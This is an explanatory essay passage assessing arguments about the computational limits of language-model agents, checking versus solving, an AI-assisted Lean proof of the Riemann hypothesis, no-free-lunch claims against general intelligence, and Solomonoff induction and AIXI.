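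The paper got little attention until *Wired* covered it some months later. Vishal Sikka told the magazine about agents, "There is no way they can be reliable," and agreed that people should forget about having them run nuclear power plants. Futurism then published a report by Landymore headlined *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The headline is much broader than the paper's claim, which covers only tasks above a certain complexity.

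### One pass and many passes

The figure of N²·*d* covers one pass through the model, which produces one token, so an answer of T tokens takes T passes. Software usually stores earlier results to reduce the computation in later passes, but the total still grows with every token. Sikka and Sikka describe this token-by-token process, but then compare the whole task with a single pass. In an online discussion of *Hallucination Stations*, hwayne compares their argument to saying that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

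The formula also greatly underestimates the computation in one pass when the input is short. Llama 3.2 represents each token by 3,072 numbers, so for 17 tokens N²·*d* is less than a million, while the measured count was over 100,000 times higher. With short inputs, nearly all the operations come from multiplying by the model's weights. This version has about 3.2 billion weights, and two operations per weight for each of 17 tokens comes to about 109 billion. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes only a million multiplications, so the operation count is no reason to think the model couldn't do it in one pass. The model may still be unable to, because nobody can redirect its operations to whatever task is at hand.

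The matrix example fails even if the formula is right. A prompt that spells out two *n*-by-*n* matrices contains at least 2*n*² tokens, so N² is at least 4*n*⁴, which is more than the *n*³ steps the task needs. The same problem affects another of the paper's examples, finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network from a table of distances.

Sikka and Sikka also treat finding the number of strings of length *k* as if it were as hard as listing them. With *n* tokens, the number is *n*ᵏ, so two tokens make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 strings of length ten. They allow that a model may "accidentally" give a correct answer without doing enough steps, but they count that as a hallucination too, so by their definition anyone who reaches a correct answer by a shortcut is hallucinating.

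### What the time-hierarchy theorem proves

To turn their intuition into a theorem, Sikka and Sikka cite the time-hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. It shows that computers can solve more problems with more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in *n*².

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program, *n* symbols long, and runs that program on its own text for up to *n*² steps. If the program answers in time, D outputs the opposite. D needs somewhat more than *n*² steps, because imitating a program and counting its steps both take time. Suppose another program, E, always gave the same answers as D but within *n*² steps. When D receives E's text, it runs E on that text to the end and outputs the opposite of E's answer,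 which contradicts the assumption that they always agree. Leaving aside some details about constant factors, this shows that no program can solve D's problem in *n*² steps.

So there are always problems that need more time than a given limit allows. But Hartmanis and Stearns constructed theirs specifically to exceed the limit, and the theorem doesn't show that multiplying matrices or planning a route would exceed it too. Showing that would take a separate proof that *every* method for the task is slow, and such proofs are rare. The school method for multiplying matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about *n*²·⁸¹, and nobody has proved that the task needs much more than *n*² steps.

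Sikka and Sikka also measure the 20-city problem by the slowest obvious method. There are 19!/2, or about 6 × 10¹⁶, possible round trips, but a method that Michael Held and Richard Karp published in 1962 avoids comparing them all. For each set of cities and each possible last city in that set, it stores the length of the shortest route from the starting point through the whole set, but not the order of the stops. It works out the larger sets from the smaller ones. This takes about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, or roughly 4 × 10⁸ for 20 cities. A laptop can do that in seconds, and Llama 3.2 used about 260 times as many operations to process 17 tokens.

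Held and Karp's method still takes exponential time, about 10³⁴ steps for 100 cities. But that is a worst-case guarantee, and other methods often need far fewer steps. In 2006 the program Concorde proved that a particular tour through 85,900 locations on a computer chip was the shortest possible.

### Reasoning models and written steps

Reasoning models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, which gives them many more passes. Sikka and Sikka don't believe this overcomes the limit. They give two reasons, but say they will analyse the question more rigorously later.

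Their first reason is that a single step of the task may be too hard for one pass, because each pass does no more work than before. But a model can break a hard step into easier ones. In the proof by Lewandowski and colleagues, a model can run any program by looking up one pair of symbols at a time.

The second reason is that models have far too few tokens for many complex tasks. This is true of some tasks, but the number of tokens a model may write depends on its developers and on what users will pay, not on a theorem. Sikka and Sikka cite research at Apple in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs. Each move is easy to work out, but *n* discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 discs take 1,023 and 20 discs take more than a million. A model that can run code could write a few lines of code that print every move.

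Sikka and Sikka concede that several language models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". Vishal Sikka also told *Wired* that developers can build components around a model that overcome its limitations. These concessions undermine most of the argument. When a model writes 1,000 tokens, it does the same computation as 1,000 copies that each add one token to a text and pass it on. If the copies can exceed the limit together, so can one model that runs repeatedly. An agent is normally a model running in a loop with other software, so it already has such components.

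A sound result close to this argument concerns the depth of a pass, not the number of operations. A transformer sends information through a fixed number of layers, each of which performs many operations in parallel. A longer input adds operations to each layer but doesn't add layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that one pass can therefore compute only what a fixed-depth circuit of simple components, such as majority votes, can compute. Such circuits can add and sort numbers. They can also multiply matrices, because each entry of the product can be computed separately.

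Transformers apparently can't follow a long chain of changes in a single pass. Suppose five cups are on a table, and the model is given a list of instructions such as "swap the first and the fourth". If a widely believed conjecture in circuit complexity is true, no transformer can tell in a single pass where each cup ends up once the list is long enough. But if the model writes down the order of the cups after every swap, each step is trivial.

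Merrill and Sabharwal went on to prove that written steps remove the limit in general. With a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of the input, a transformer can solve every tractable problem. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T components. (In both results, the model's precision or size grows slowly with the input, so they have the gap that Cui and colleagues criticised in proofs of universality.)

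More recent research has examined how many steps a model needs. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) uses a simplified model of attention that restricts how much information can flow between parts of the text. In this model, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the input for three tasks, including deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s and whether a path connects two points in a network. Longer inputs therefore take more computation, but this doesn't make the tasks impossible.

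The theorems show what written steps *can* do, but a real model may use its extra tokens differently. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a 2024 experiment, co-authored by Merrill, in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots let a model do more work in parallel, but they can't record the order of the cups, so they shouldn't help with a long series of swaps.

### Finding an answer and checking it

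Sikka and Sikka's claim about agents checking each other also requires that checking an answer take at least as long as finding it. They write that verification "is often harder than the task itself". hwayne objects that this confuses the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to check a solution, since many problems that seem to take exponential time to solve have solutions that are quick to check.

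Matrix multiplication, their own example, can be checked quickly with a method Rūsiņš Freivalds described in 1977. Suppose an agent claims that the product of two 100-by-100 matrices, A and B, is C. The checker picks a list of 100 random whole numbers between 1 and a million. It multiplies B by the list, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times the list. This takes 30,000 multiplications, instead of the million needed to recompute the product by the standard method, and a wrong C has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing.

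How hard it is to check an agent's route through 20 cities depends on what the agent claims. If it claims that the route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, the checker only has to make sure that the route visits every city and add up 20 distances. If it claims that its route is the shortest, checking is much harder, because nobody knows a quick method that always works. Sikka and Sikka chose the second kind of claim, but a delivery company may be satisfied with the first.

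An unreliable agent can be useful if its work is easy to check. *Automation and Validation* (2025) gives the example of an AI that is right 90% of the time, which could be very valuable to someone who can identify the other 10%. If the check is perfect and the mistakes are independent, three attempts will all fail in only one case in a thousand. Many checks are weaker than this; for instance, confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs catches only some mistakes.

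### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of work that is hard to do and easy to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, is a complex number whose real part is ½. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

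Finding the proof was very hard. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by an unreleased version of Claude, which failed but improved a related result. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that the eventual proof took months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician, and doubts that current AI could have found it alone. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Alpöge's own account that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

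The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that a small program called the kernel must accept every Lean proof, so nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever wrote it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one independent checker accepted the entire proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another in just under 28 minutes on 80. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

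AI did much of the checking too. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, did the same and also found no errors. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Claude wrote con-leche, the fastest checker, and proved it consistent under Breitner's heavy supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked that proof. So agents can use a program to check work far too long for them to reason through line by line.

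The checkers can be wrong. Breitner says that AI models found bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, which is one reason for using several. Con-leche's guarantee also assumes that set theory is consistent, and de Moura warns that the compiler might have bugs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, whose compiler is unlikely to have the same bugs.

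A checker also can't verify that the formal statement matches what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3, but the false version uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which about 290 came with Lean code. In around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case, because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

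Most of the jobs people give to agents cannot be stated exactly. No proof checker can certify that a business plan is sensible or that a holiday will suit the family. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Even if he is right, a great deal of ordinary work cannot be definitely tested.

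Some exactly stated tasks are also hard to check. Sikka and Sikka point out that the number of states a program can be in grows exponentially with the number of its components, so checking every state of a large design is infeasible. Other questions about programs are undecidable. Long tasks also give an agent many chances to make a mistake, as they did when Lima and colleagues had models simulate Turing machines.

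Some tasks are too long for any machine, not only for language models. Sikka and Sikka are right that no language model will ever list all the strings of length 100 that can be made from two tokens. There are about 10³⁰ of them, and a computer that printed a billion every second would need some 40 trillion years to finish.

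## The no-free-lunch argument that general intelligence cannot exist

The no-free-lunch theorem shows that no learner can do better than chance on average over all possible problems. Several well-known researchers have concluded from this that general intelligence can't exist, in machines or in people, and some have gone on to argue that fears of superintelligence are misplaced. The theorem is true and easy to prove, but how much it matters depends on how many of those problems anyone will ever face.

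### Counting the functions that fit

Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no to strings of three bits. There are eight such strings, and the learner has seen the correct answers to six of them: no for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and yes for 100 and 101. Now it has to answer for 110 and 111. Most people would say yes to both, because so far the answer has been yes exactly when the first bit was 1. But four functions fit the six examples:

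| | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|
| Function A | yes | yes |
| Function B | yes | no |
| Function C | no | yes |
| Function D | no | no |

For each unseen string, two of the four functions give yes and two give no. A learner that answers yes to both strings gets two right if the true function is A, one if it is B or C, and none if it is D, so its average is one. Any other pair of answers has the same average, and so does tossing a coin. This holds whatever the first six answers were. So, averaged over all 256 yes-or-no functions of three bits, every learner gets half of the unseen strings right.

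*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) counts the functions that fit a learner's data in the general case. If there are *n* inputs with *k* possible answers each, and the learner has seen the answers to *m* of them, then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen input, exactly *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each possible answer. Every answer is therefore right for 1/*k* of the functions, the success rate of a blind guess.

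David Wolpert published no-free-lunch theorems about learning in 1996, and in 1997 he and William Macready proved a version for search, where the aim is to find a good option by trying options one at a time. If every way of assigning values to the options is equally likely, any two methods that never try the same option twice have the same chance of producing any particular sequence of values. For example, if three closed boxes each hold either a prize or nothing, there are eight possible arrangements, and in six of them a searcher finds a prize within two boxes. This is true whatever order the searcher chooses, even if the contents of the first box determine which one to open next. On the same kind of average, a method that always moves uphill is no better at finding the highest point than one that always moves downhill.

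Both versions give every function equal weight, which amounts to assuming that a separate coin toss settled each answer. The answers a learner has seen then contain no information about the rest, so no method of learning helps. The weights don't have to be equal. In 2001 Schumacher, Vose and Whitley showed that the search version holds for any collection of functions that stays the same when the options are shuffled. But real problems rarely form such a collection. On a map of a mountain range, neighbouring points usually have similar heights, and shuffling the points would destroy that pattern.

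### Who pays for the lunch

Suppose that in some world the only functions that occur are the six that copy or reverse one of the three bits. A learner in this world checks whether the six answers it has seen fit one of these functions. If they do, it uses that function, and otherwise it tosses a coin. It gets both unseen strings right for all six functions, while a learner that always tosses a coin averages one out of two.

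Over all 256 functions, the learner and the coin-tosser still tie, as the theorem requires. The learner's six successes are offset by failures on exactly six other functions, each of which follows one of the rules on the strings the learner has seen and reverses it on the two it hasn't. On the other 244 functions, the two do equally well on average. The six functions on which the learner fails never occur in this world, so its assumption does no harm. One learner can therefore beat another on every problem that anyone encounters, provided that it loses on some that never arise.

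The theorem does show that a learner needs an assumption of this kind, called an inductive bias. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, which turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these three values. The obvious guess is the function that leaves every number unchanged, which turns 0 into 0. Another is *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, which turns 0 into 9.

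Choosing from a small class of rules doesn't solve the problem, because we can't tell from three examples which class to pick. The obvious rule belongs to one class of 361 formulas, and the strange rule belongs to another class of the same size. The sample complexity formula gives each class the same guarantee, provided the true rule is in that class.

Experience cannot supply the first bias either. Ebtekar and colleagues repeat the count with whole problems in place of inputs, and find that however many problems a learner has solved, the next one could still be any function. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution. Each creature in a huge population is born with a fixed function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day a new number arrives, and every creature whose function changes it dies. After three days, all the survivors have functions that leave 4, 8 and 11 unchanged. But if every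 function was equally common in the original population, only one survivor in 19 will live through the fourth day. Real evolution presumably got started because simple arrangements of molecules are much more common than complicated ones, so the first "functions" were far from an even sample.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the machine-learning software Keras, used the theorem in an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI slightly better than people at designing AI would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines had left human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI.)

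Chollet wrote that we know there is no general intelligence because "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems". He concluded that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are specialised in being octopuses. He doubted that a newborn human brain put into an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea would survive more than a few days. The argument persuaded some people, including one reader who wrote about it in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a post on the forum LessWrong. This reader had thought that finding a "God's algorithm" for optimisation would be among the great achievements of the century, but Chollet convinced them that it was impossible.

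MIRI quotes Scott Aaronson as calling the no-free-lunch theorem trivial and saying that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

Yudkowsky's reply compares three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. The first always gives heads a 73% chance. The second is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It starts at 50%, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and is about 2/3 after 150 heads and 75 tails. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the first method is perfect, but Laplace's rule does nearly as well within a couple of hundred tosses. If the true figure is 7%, Laplace's rule moves towards it while the first method stays at 73%. The third predictor is a person, who can also notice the repeating pattern in HTTHTTHTT, where Laplace's rule would settle on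 a one-third chance of heads. Each predictor works for a wider range of coins than the one before, even though none of them can beat 50% on a fair coin.

Under the theorem, a predictor that beats chance on some sequences must do worse than chance on others, but the loss can be tiny. Fewer than one in 10³⁶ of the possible sequences of 1,000 tosses contain at least 700 heads or at least 700 tails, so a predictor could do very well on all of those and still average out at chance by doing imperceptibly worse on the rest. In Yudkowsky's words, "It may not be a free lunch, but it's not all that expensive". He adds that we don't live in a universe of random sequences, so we needn't care how badly we would do in one.

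He treats the octopus in the same way. Natural selection never prepared people for the Moon, but they managed to walk on it, which an octopus couldn't have done, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to guide them. If people had to control an octopus-like robot from a console, he expects they would learn, as they have learned to fly planes.

This is a good answer to the argument from the theorem. It doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen, and Yudkowsky wrote that he was assessing only Chollet's arguments. Some of Chollet's other reasons, such as the possibility that bottlenecks will slow progress, don't depend on the theorem.

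The neuroscientist Erik Hoel reached a similar conclusion in the same year. *Intelligence is not Artificial* quotes him as writing, "Superintelligence is a free lunch, and there are no free lunches". He argued that a mutation that suits an organism to one environment makes it less suited to others, and that perhaps people also get worse at one thing as they get better at another. Such trade-offs exist, but they don't follow from the theorem, because the losses it requires can all fall on problems that never occur. Biologists and engineers have to find out case by case whether improving one useful skill worsens another; learning to read, for example, doesn't usually make children worse at arithmetic.

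### Blake Richards's doubts about AGI

Blake Richards, who works on neuroscience and AI, told an interviewer that the theorem was one of his two reasons for disliking the term AGI. If AGI means a system that is good at literally anything, he said, then mathematicians have proved it impossible. But he pointed out that the proof covers all possible tasks, including some very bizarre ones. No proof, he said, rules out a system that is good at everything we might want it to do. Humans show that an impressive level of generality is possible, and he didn't rule out a higher one.

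He still predicted that no single system would fold proteins, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and also chat about a grandmother's latest visit. He based this on experimental evidence. Large language models had transferred their skills impressively to related tasks, but nobody had convincingly shown that they could transfer them to arbitrary tasks. He also read the data on Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task at once, as showing that training within one domain still helped more than training across all of them.

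That was reasonable evidence about the networks of the time, and the right kind for the question. Later models have made the prediction look less certain. Claude, for example, works on mathematics, writes software and holds ordinary conversations.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument reached a much larger audience in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, appeared on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025). The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that human generality is "simply an illusion". His main example was chess, which he said people are terrible at because they don't have enough memory to explore the tree of possible moves. In an interview, LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he adds that if people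 had general intelligence, nobody could buy a $30 gadget that beats them at chess. He also cites the no-free-lunch theorems in that interview, and takes them to show that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently.

Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment. He wrote that brains are "extremely general", though he granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning. He argued that "in the Turing Machine sense", the architecture of a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, as approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

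LeCun answered, also on X, that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is indeed Turing complete, but hopelessly inefficient at computing most problems.

LeCun was right about this. Computational universality assumes unlimited time and memory, but practical generality depends on what a system can do with limited amounts of both. The cellular automaton Rule 110 is also computationally universal, though nobody thinks it is intelligent.

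Hassabis also moved from computing to learning. A universal machine can run any program it is given, but learning requires finding the program. His claim, taken literally, is that one architecture can learn anything computable. The diagonal argument that Xu and colleagues used against language models shows that no single program can do this for an endless supply of questions, however much data it receives. A more modest version is true, because a learner could find any rule that has a short, fast program by trying every short program, but the search would take far too long to be useful.

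Hassabis doesn't treat universality as enough for human-level AGI. In January 2026, a month after he described foundation models as approximate Turing machines, Fortune (2026) reported him saying at Davos that existing AI systems were "nowhere near" that level.

He had a better argument that doesn't rely on Turing machines. Human brains evolved for hunting and gathering, but people used them to invent chess, science and the Boeing 747. This is direct evidence that brains can do useful things far outside the conditions that shaped them, within real limits of time and memory.

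The chess example doesn't cancel that evidence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a machine's failure at some seemingly obvious tasks does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence, and the same reasoning applies to people. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the view that humans are paradigm examples of general intelligence, and that a pocket calculator lacks it despite its superhuman arithmetic. By this ordinary standard, a $30 chess computer is far less general than the person it beats.

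### Counting what a brain can represent

LeCun's reply to Hassabis also included a calculation. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose each fibre is either on or off, so each eye sends the brain a string of a million bits. Suppose also that a visual task is a yes-or-no question about one such string, such as whether a cat is in view. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings, a number with 301,030 digits. Each string can get either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible visual tasks.

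A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. If 32 bits are enough to describe each one, then 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe them all, and the brain can represent at most 2^(3.2×10^15) functions. This is a vanishingly small share of the total. LeCun had made a similar argument years earlier in AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, concluding that "we are ridiculously specialized". (He gave the number of functions there as 2^1,000,000, which is actually the number of strings.)

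The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite device. Anything with *k* bits of memory can represent at most 2ᵏ functions. A computer that stored one bit on each of the 10⁸⁰ or so atoms in the visible universe could represent at most 2^(10^80) functions. That is also a vanishingly small share of the total, because 10⁸⁰ has only 81 digits, while 2^1,000,000 has about 300,000. To represent even one in a million of the functions, a device would need only about 20 bits less memory than a complete list of answers to all 2^1,000,000 strings. An ant, a person and the most powerful AI that physics allows would all fail this test by practically the same margin. The count therefore can't show that people are more specialised than anything else could be, and it sets no useful limit on machines.

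Almost all the functions in the count are also useless. They follow no rule shorter than the full list of answers, and nearly all the strings would look like static on an old television. Somebody who sees ten new images a second for 80 years sees about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ images. There are 2^(2.5×10^10) ways of answering yes or no to all of them, which is far fewer than 2^(3.2×10^15). On LeCun's estimate, the brain has more than 100,000 bits for every image it will ever receive. That is only an upper limit, and no real brain could learn arbitrary answers to billions of images. Still, the count alone doesn't rule out a brain that could give any pattern of answers to everything its owner ever sees, because the enormous gap comes from images that nobody will see.

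On the AI Podcast, LeCun also described a thought experiment that is much better evidence of specialisation. Somebody cuts an infant's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points in the scene would then reach parts of the visual cortex that are far apart. Since neurons there connect mainly to others nearby, LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other children.

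If he is right, the visual cortex has a strong built-in assumption that neighbouring points belong together. This inductive bias is a good one because the real world is like the map of mountains, not the shuffled version. But not every learner has to be limited by it. A computer could probably work out most of the original order by checking which fibres tend to be active together, and then unscramble the signal. It would be more general than the visual cortex in this respect without losing anything that matters.

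### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues developed his view into a proposal for the whole field, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that the usual definitions of AGI all fail. They say a definition that covers every computable task is not feasible because of the no-free-lunch theorem, and one that covers only what people can do isn't general because people aren't general. They reply to Hassabis that even if brains are roughly Turing complete, limited memory, time and attention leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

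They also argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since an ordinary computer can beat him. By the same reasoning, nobody is tall, because trees are taller. Words such as "tall" and "general" usually involve a comparison, and people can use them sensibly without claiming that anything reaches the maximum.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. An SAI could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks humans can't. The paper proposes measuring progress towards SAI by how quickly a system learns new skills.

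Much of their case for specialisation rests on the no-free-lunch theorem, and that part is weak. They restate the theorem as the claim that spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. But the theorem isn't about energy, and would hold even if energy were unlimited. The restated claim also assumes that every task needs its own share. A short program for multiplying whole numbers can handle infinitely many multiplications, because one method works for them all. How thinly a general system has to spread its resources depends on how much its tasks have in common.

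They also argue that a system devoted to one domain will typically beat one that spends part of its capacity on unrelated tasks. The theorem can't support this, because it applies equally to specialists. A protein-folding program and a chatbot perform equally well when their results are averaged evenly over all possible problems, and neither beats chance. Anyone who wants to show that specialists are better has to choose some real tasks and compare the two on those.

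Goldfeder and colleagues do have some evidence that specialization helps. DeepMind's AlphaFold made major progress on predicting protein structures by concentrating on that task, and researchers have found cases of "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a network worse at another. But Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can also help when the tasks share some structure. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, the size of the network and the training method.

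They conclude that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry, but they make an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for example by sending different queries to different parts of its network. With this exception, their conclusion is mostly advice about how to arrange a system's parts. A robot with one component for proteins and another for laundry would still do both jobs.

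SAI shares a problem that Goldfeder and colleagues see in AGI. They object that nobody can measure performance across an endless list of tasks, but measuring how fast a system learns also requires choosing which skills to test, and the choice affects the result. A system that already knows Spanish, for example, will learn Portuguese much faster than Korean. They limit SAI to tasks with "utility" but leave it to others to define the term.

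Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no claim about AGI has a definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each occurs, how to score performance and what resources the system may use. This seems right, and it applies equally to SAI. Majumdar also proves that very small changes in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as an AGI. The importance of this result depends largely on how one measures a small change. If the new mix makes no group of tasks more than one percentage point more common, the system's success rate can't fall by more than one point, so only a system that barely qualified before could stop qualifying.

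AISafety.info's *What are the no free lunch theorems* explains that the no-free-lunch theorem holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible problems. The theorem is therefore no longer an obstacle once somebody has specified the tasks. Every learner needs a bias, and no learner can excel at everything, but a single system could still beat people at every task anyone cares about and do worse only on functions that look like random noise.

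An SAI would be such a system, at least once it had learned the tasks. If people are as specialised as LeCun thinks, machines have plenty of room to surpass them. He prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" to AGI, and he told Manyika there was "no question in my mind" that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains.

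## AIXI as evidence for general superintelligence

Every learner needs a bias, and a preference for short programs works, in theory, on any data that a computer program could generate. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff based a method of prediction on this preference in 1964, and in 2000 Marcus Hutter combined the method with planning to define an ideal agent called AIXI. By one mathematical definition of intelligence, nothing can be more intelligent than AIXI. People therefore cite it as evidence that general superintelligence is possible, and study it to work out how a superintelligence would behave.

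### Solomonoff's predictor

Suppose a sequence of 0s and 1s arrives one bit at a time, and the task is to predict the next bit. Solomonoff's predictor starts with every program that a chosen universal machine can run. It gives each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, which is the chance of typing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. When a new bit arrives, the predictor discards every program whose output doesn't match. Its forecast for the next bit depends on how the remaining weight is split between programs that output a 1 next and programs that output a 0.

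After 01010101, for example, the programs that survive might include a 20-bit program that repeats 01 forever and a 30-bit program that prints those eight digits, then only 1s. The shorter program has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one, so it has far more influence on the forecast.

If some program generates the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the likelier bit, it makes at most *K* mistakes, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Each mistake makes the predictor discard programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so more than *K* mistakes would leave less than 2⁻ᴷ. But the shortest program that generates the sequence has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, and the predictor never discards it. If that program has 1,000 bits, the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even on an endless sequence.

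Many sources also involve chance, as a biased coin does. *K* is then the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for a 0 and the true one, and square it. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives Solomonoff's bound on the expected total of these squared errors over all steps:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*

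The bound holds up to a constant that doesn't depend on the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit program it is about 347. An endless series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones. (*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large, because it counts the errors for both 0 and 1.)

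The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't rule this out, because Solomonoff's predictor doesn't give every sequence equal weight. The losses that the theorem requires fall on sequences such as the results of a million coin tosses. A sequence like that almost certainly has no program much shorter than a million bits, so the bound isn't useful for it.

Experience can't supply a learner's first bias, so the preference for short programs still needs a justification. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if Solomonoff's predictor has access to all the information its designers have, another predictor can do much better only if its code already contains further information about the data, such as next year's sports results. No procedure can create that information. So if computing time doesn't matter, no realistic alternative would be substantially more accurate than Solomonoff's predictor, though the theorem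 doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor will be accurate.

### From prediction to action

AIXI acts as well as predicts. At each step it chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that could be its environment, discards those that don't match what has happened so far, and weights the rest by length as before. For each possible plan, it works out the future reward under every remaining program and takes the weighted average. It carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again using the new observation and reward.

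Suppose only two programs remain and AIXI has one turn left. In the first program, which is 10 bits long, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 12 bits long, the left lever gives nothing and the right lever gives a reward of 10. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the expected reward is 0.8 for the left lever and 2 for the right. AIXI pulls the right lever, even though it will probably get nothing. With more turns left, it would also learn which program was correct.

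In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Hutter and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, turned the same average into a measure of intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over every computable environment μ, *K*(μ) is the length of the shortest program for that environment, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI gets the highest possible score because the measure is the quantity AIXI maximises, so the result is not a discovery about intelligence.

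Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that the measure is hard to turn into a usable test, because a program can only approximate the true score. Goldfeder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, object that no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations.

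### What people conclude from AIXI

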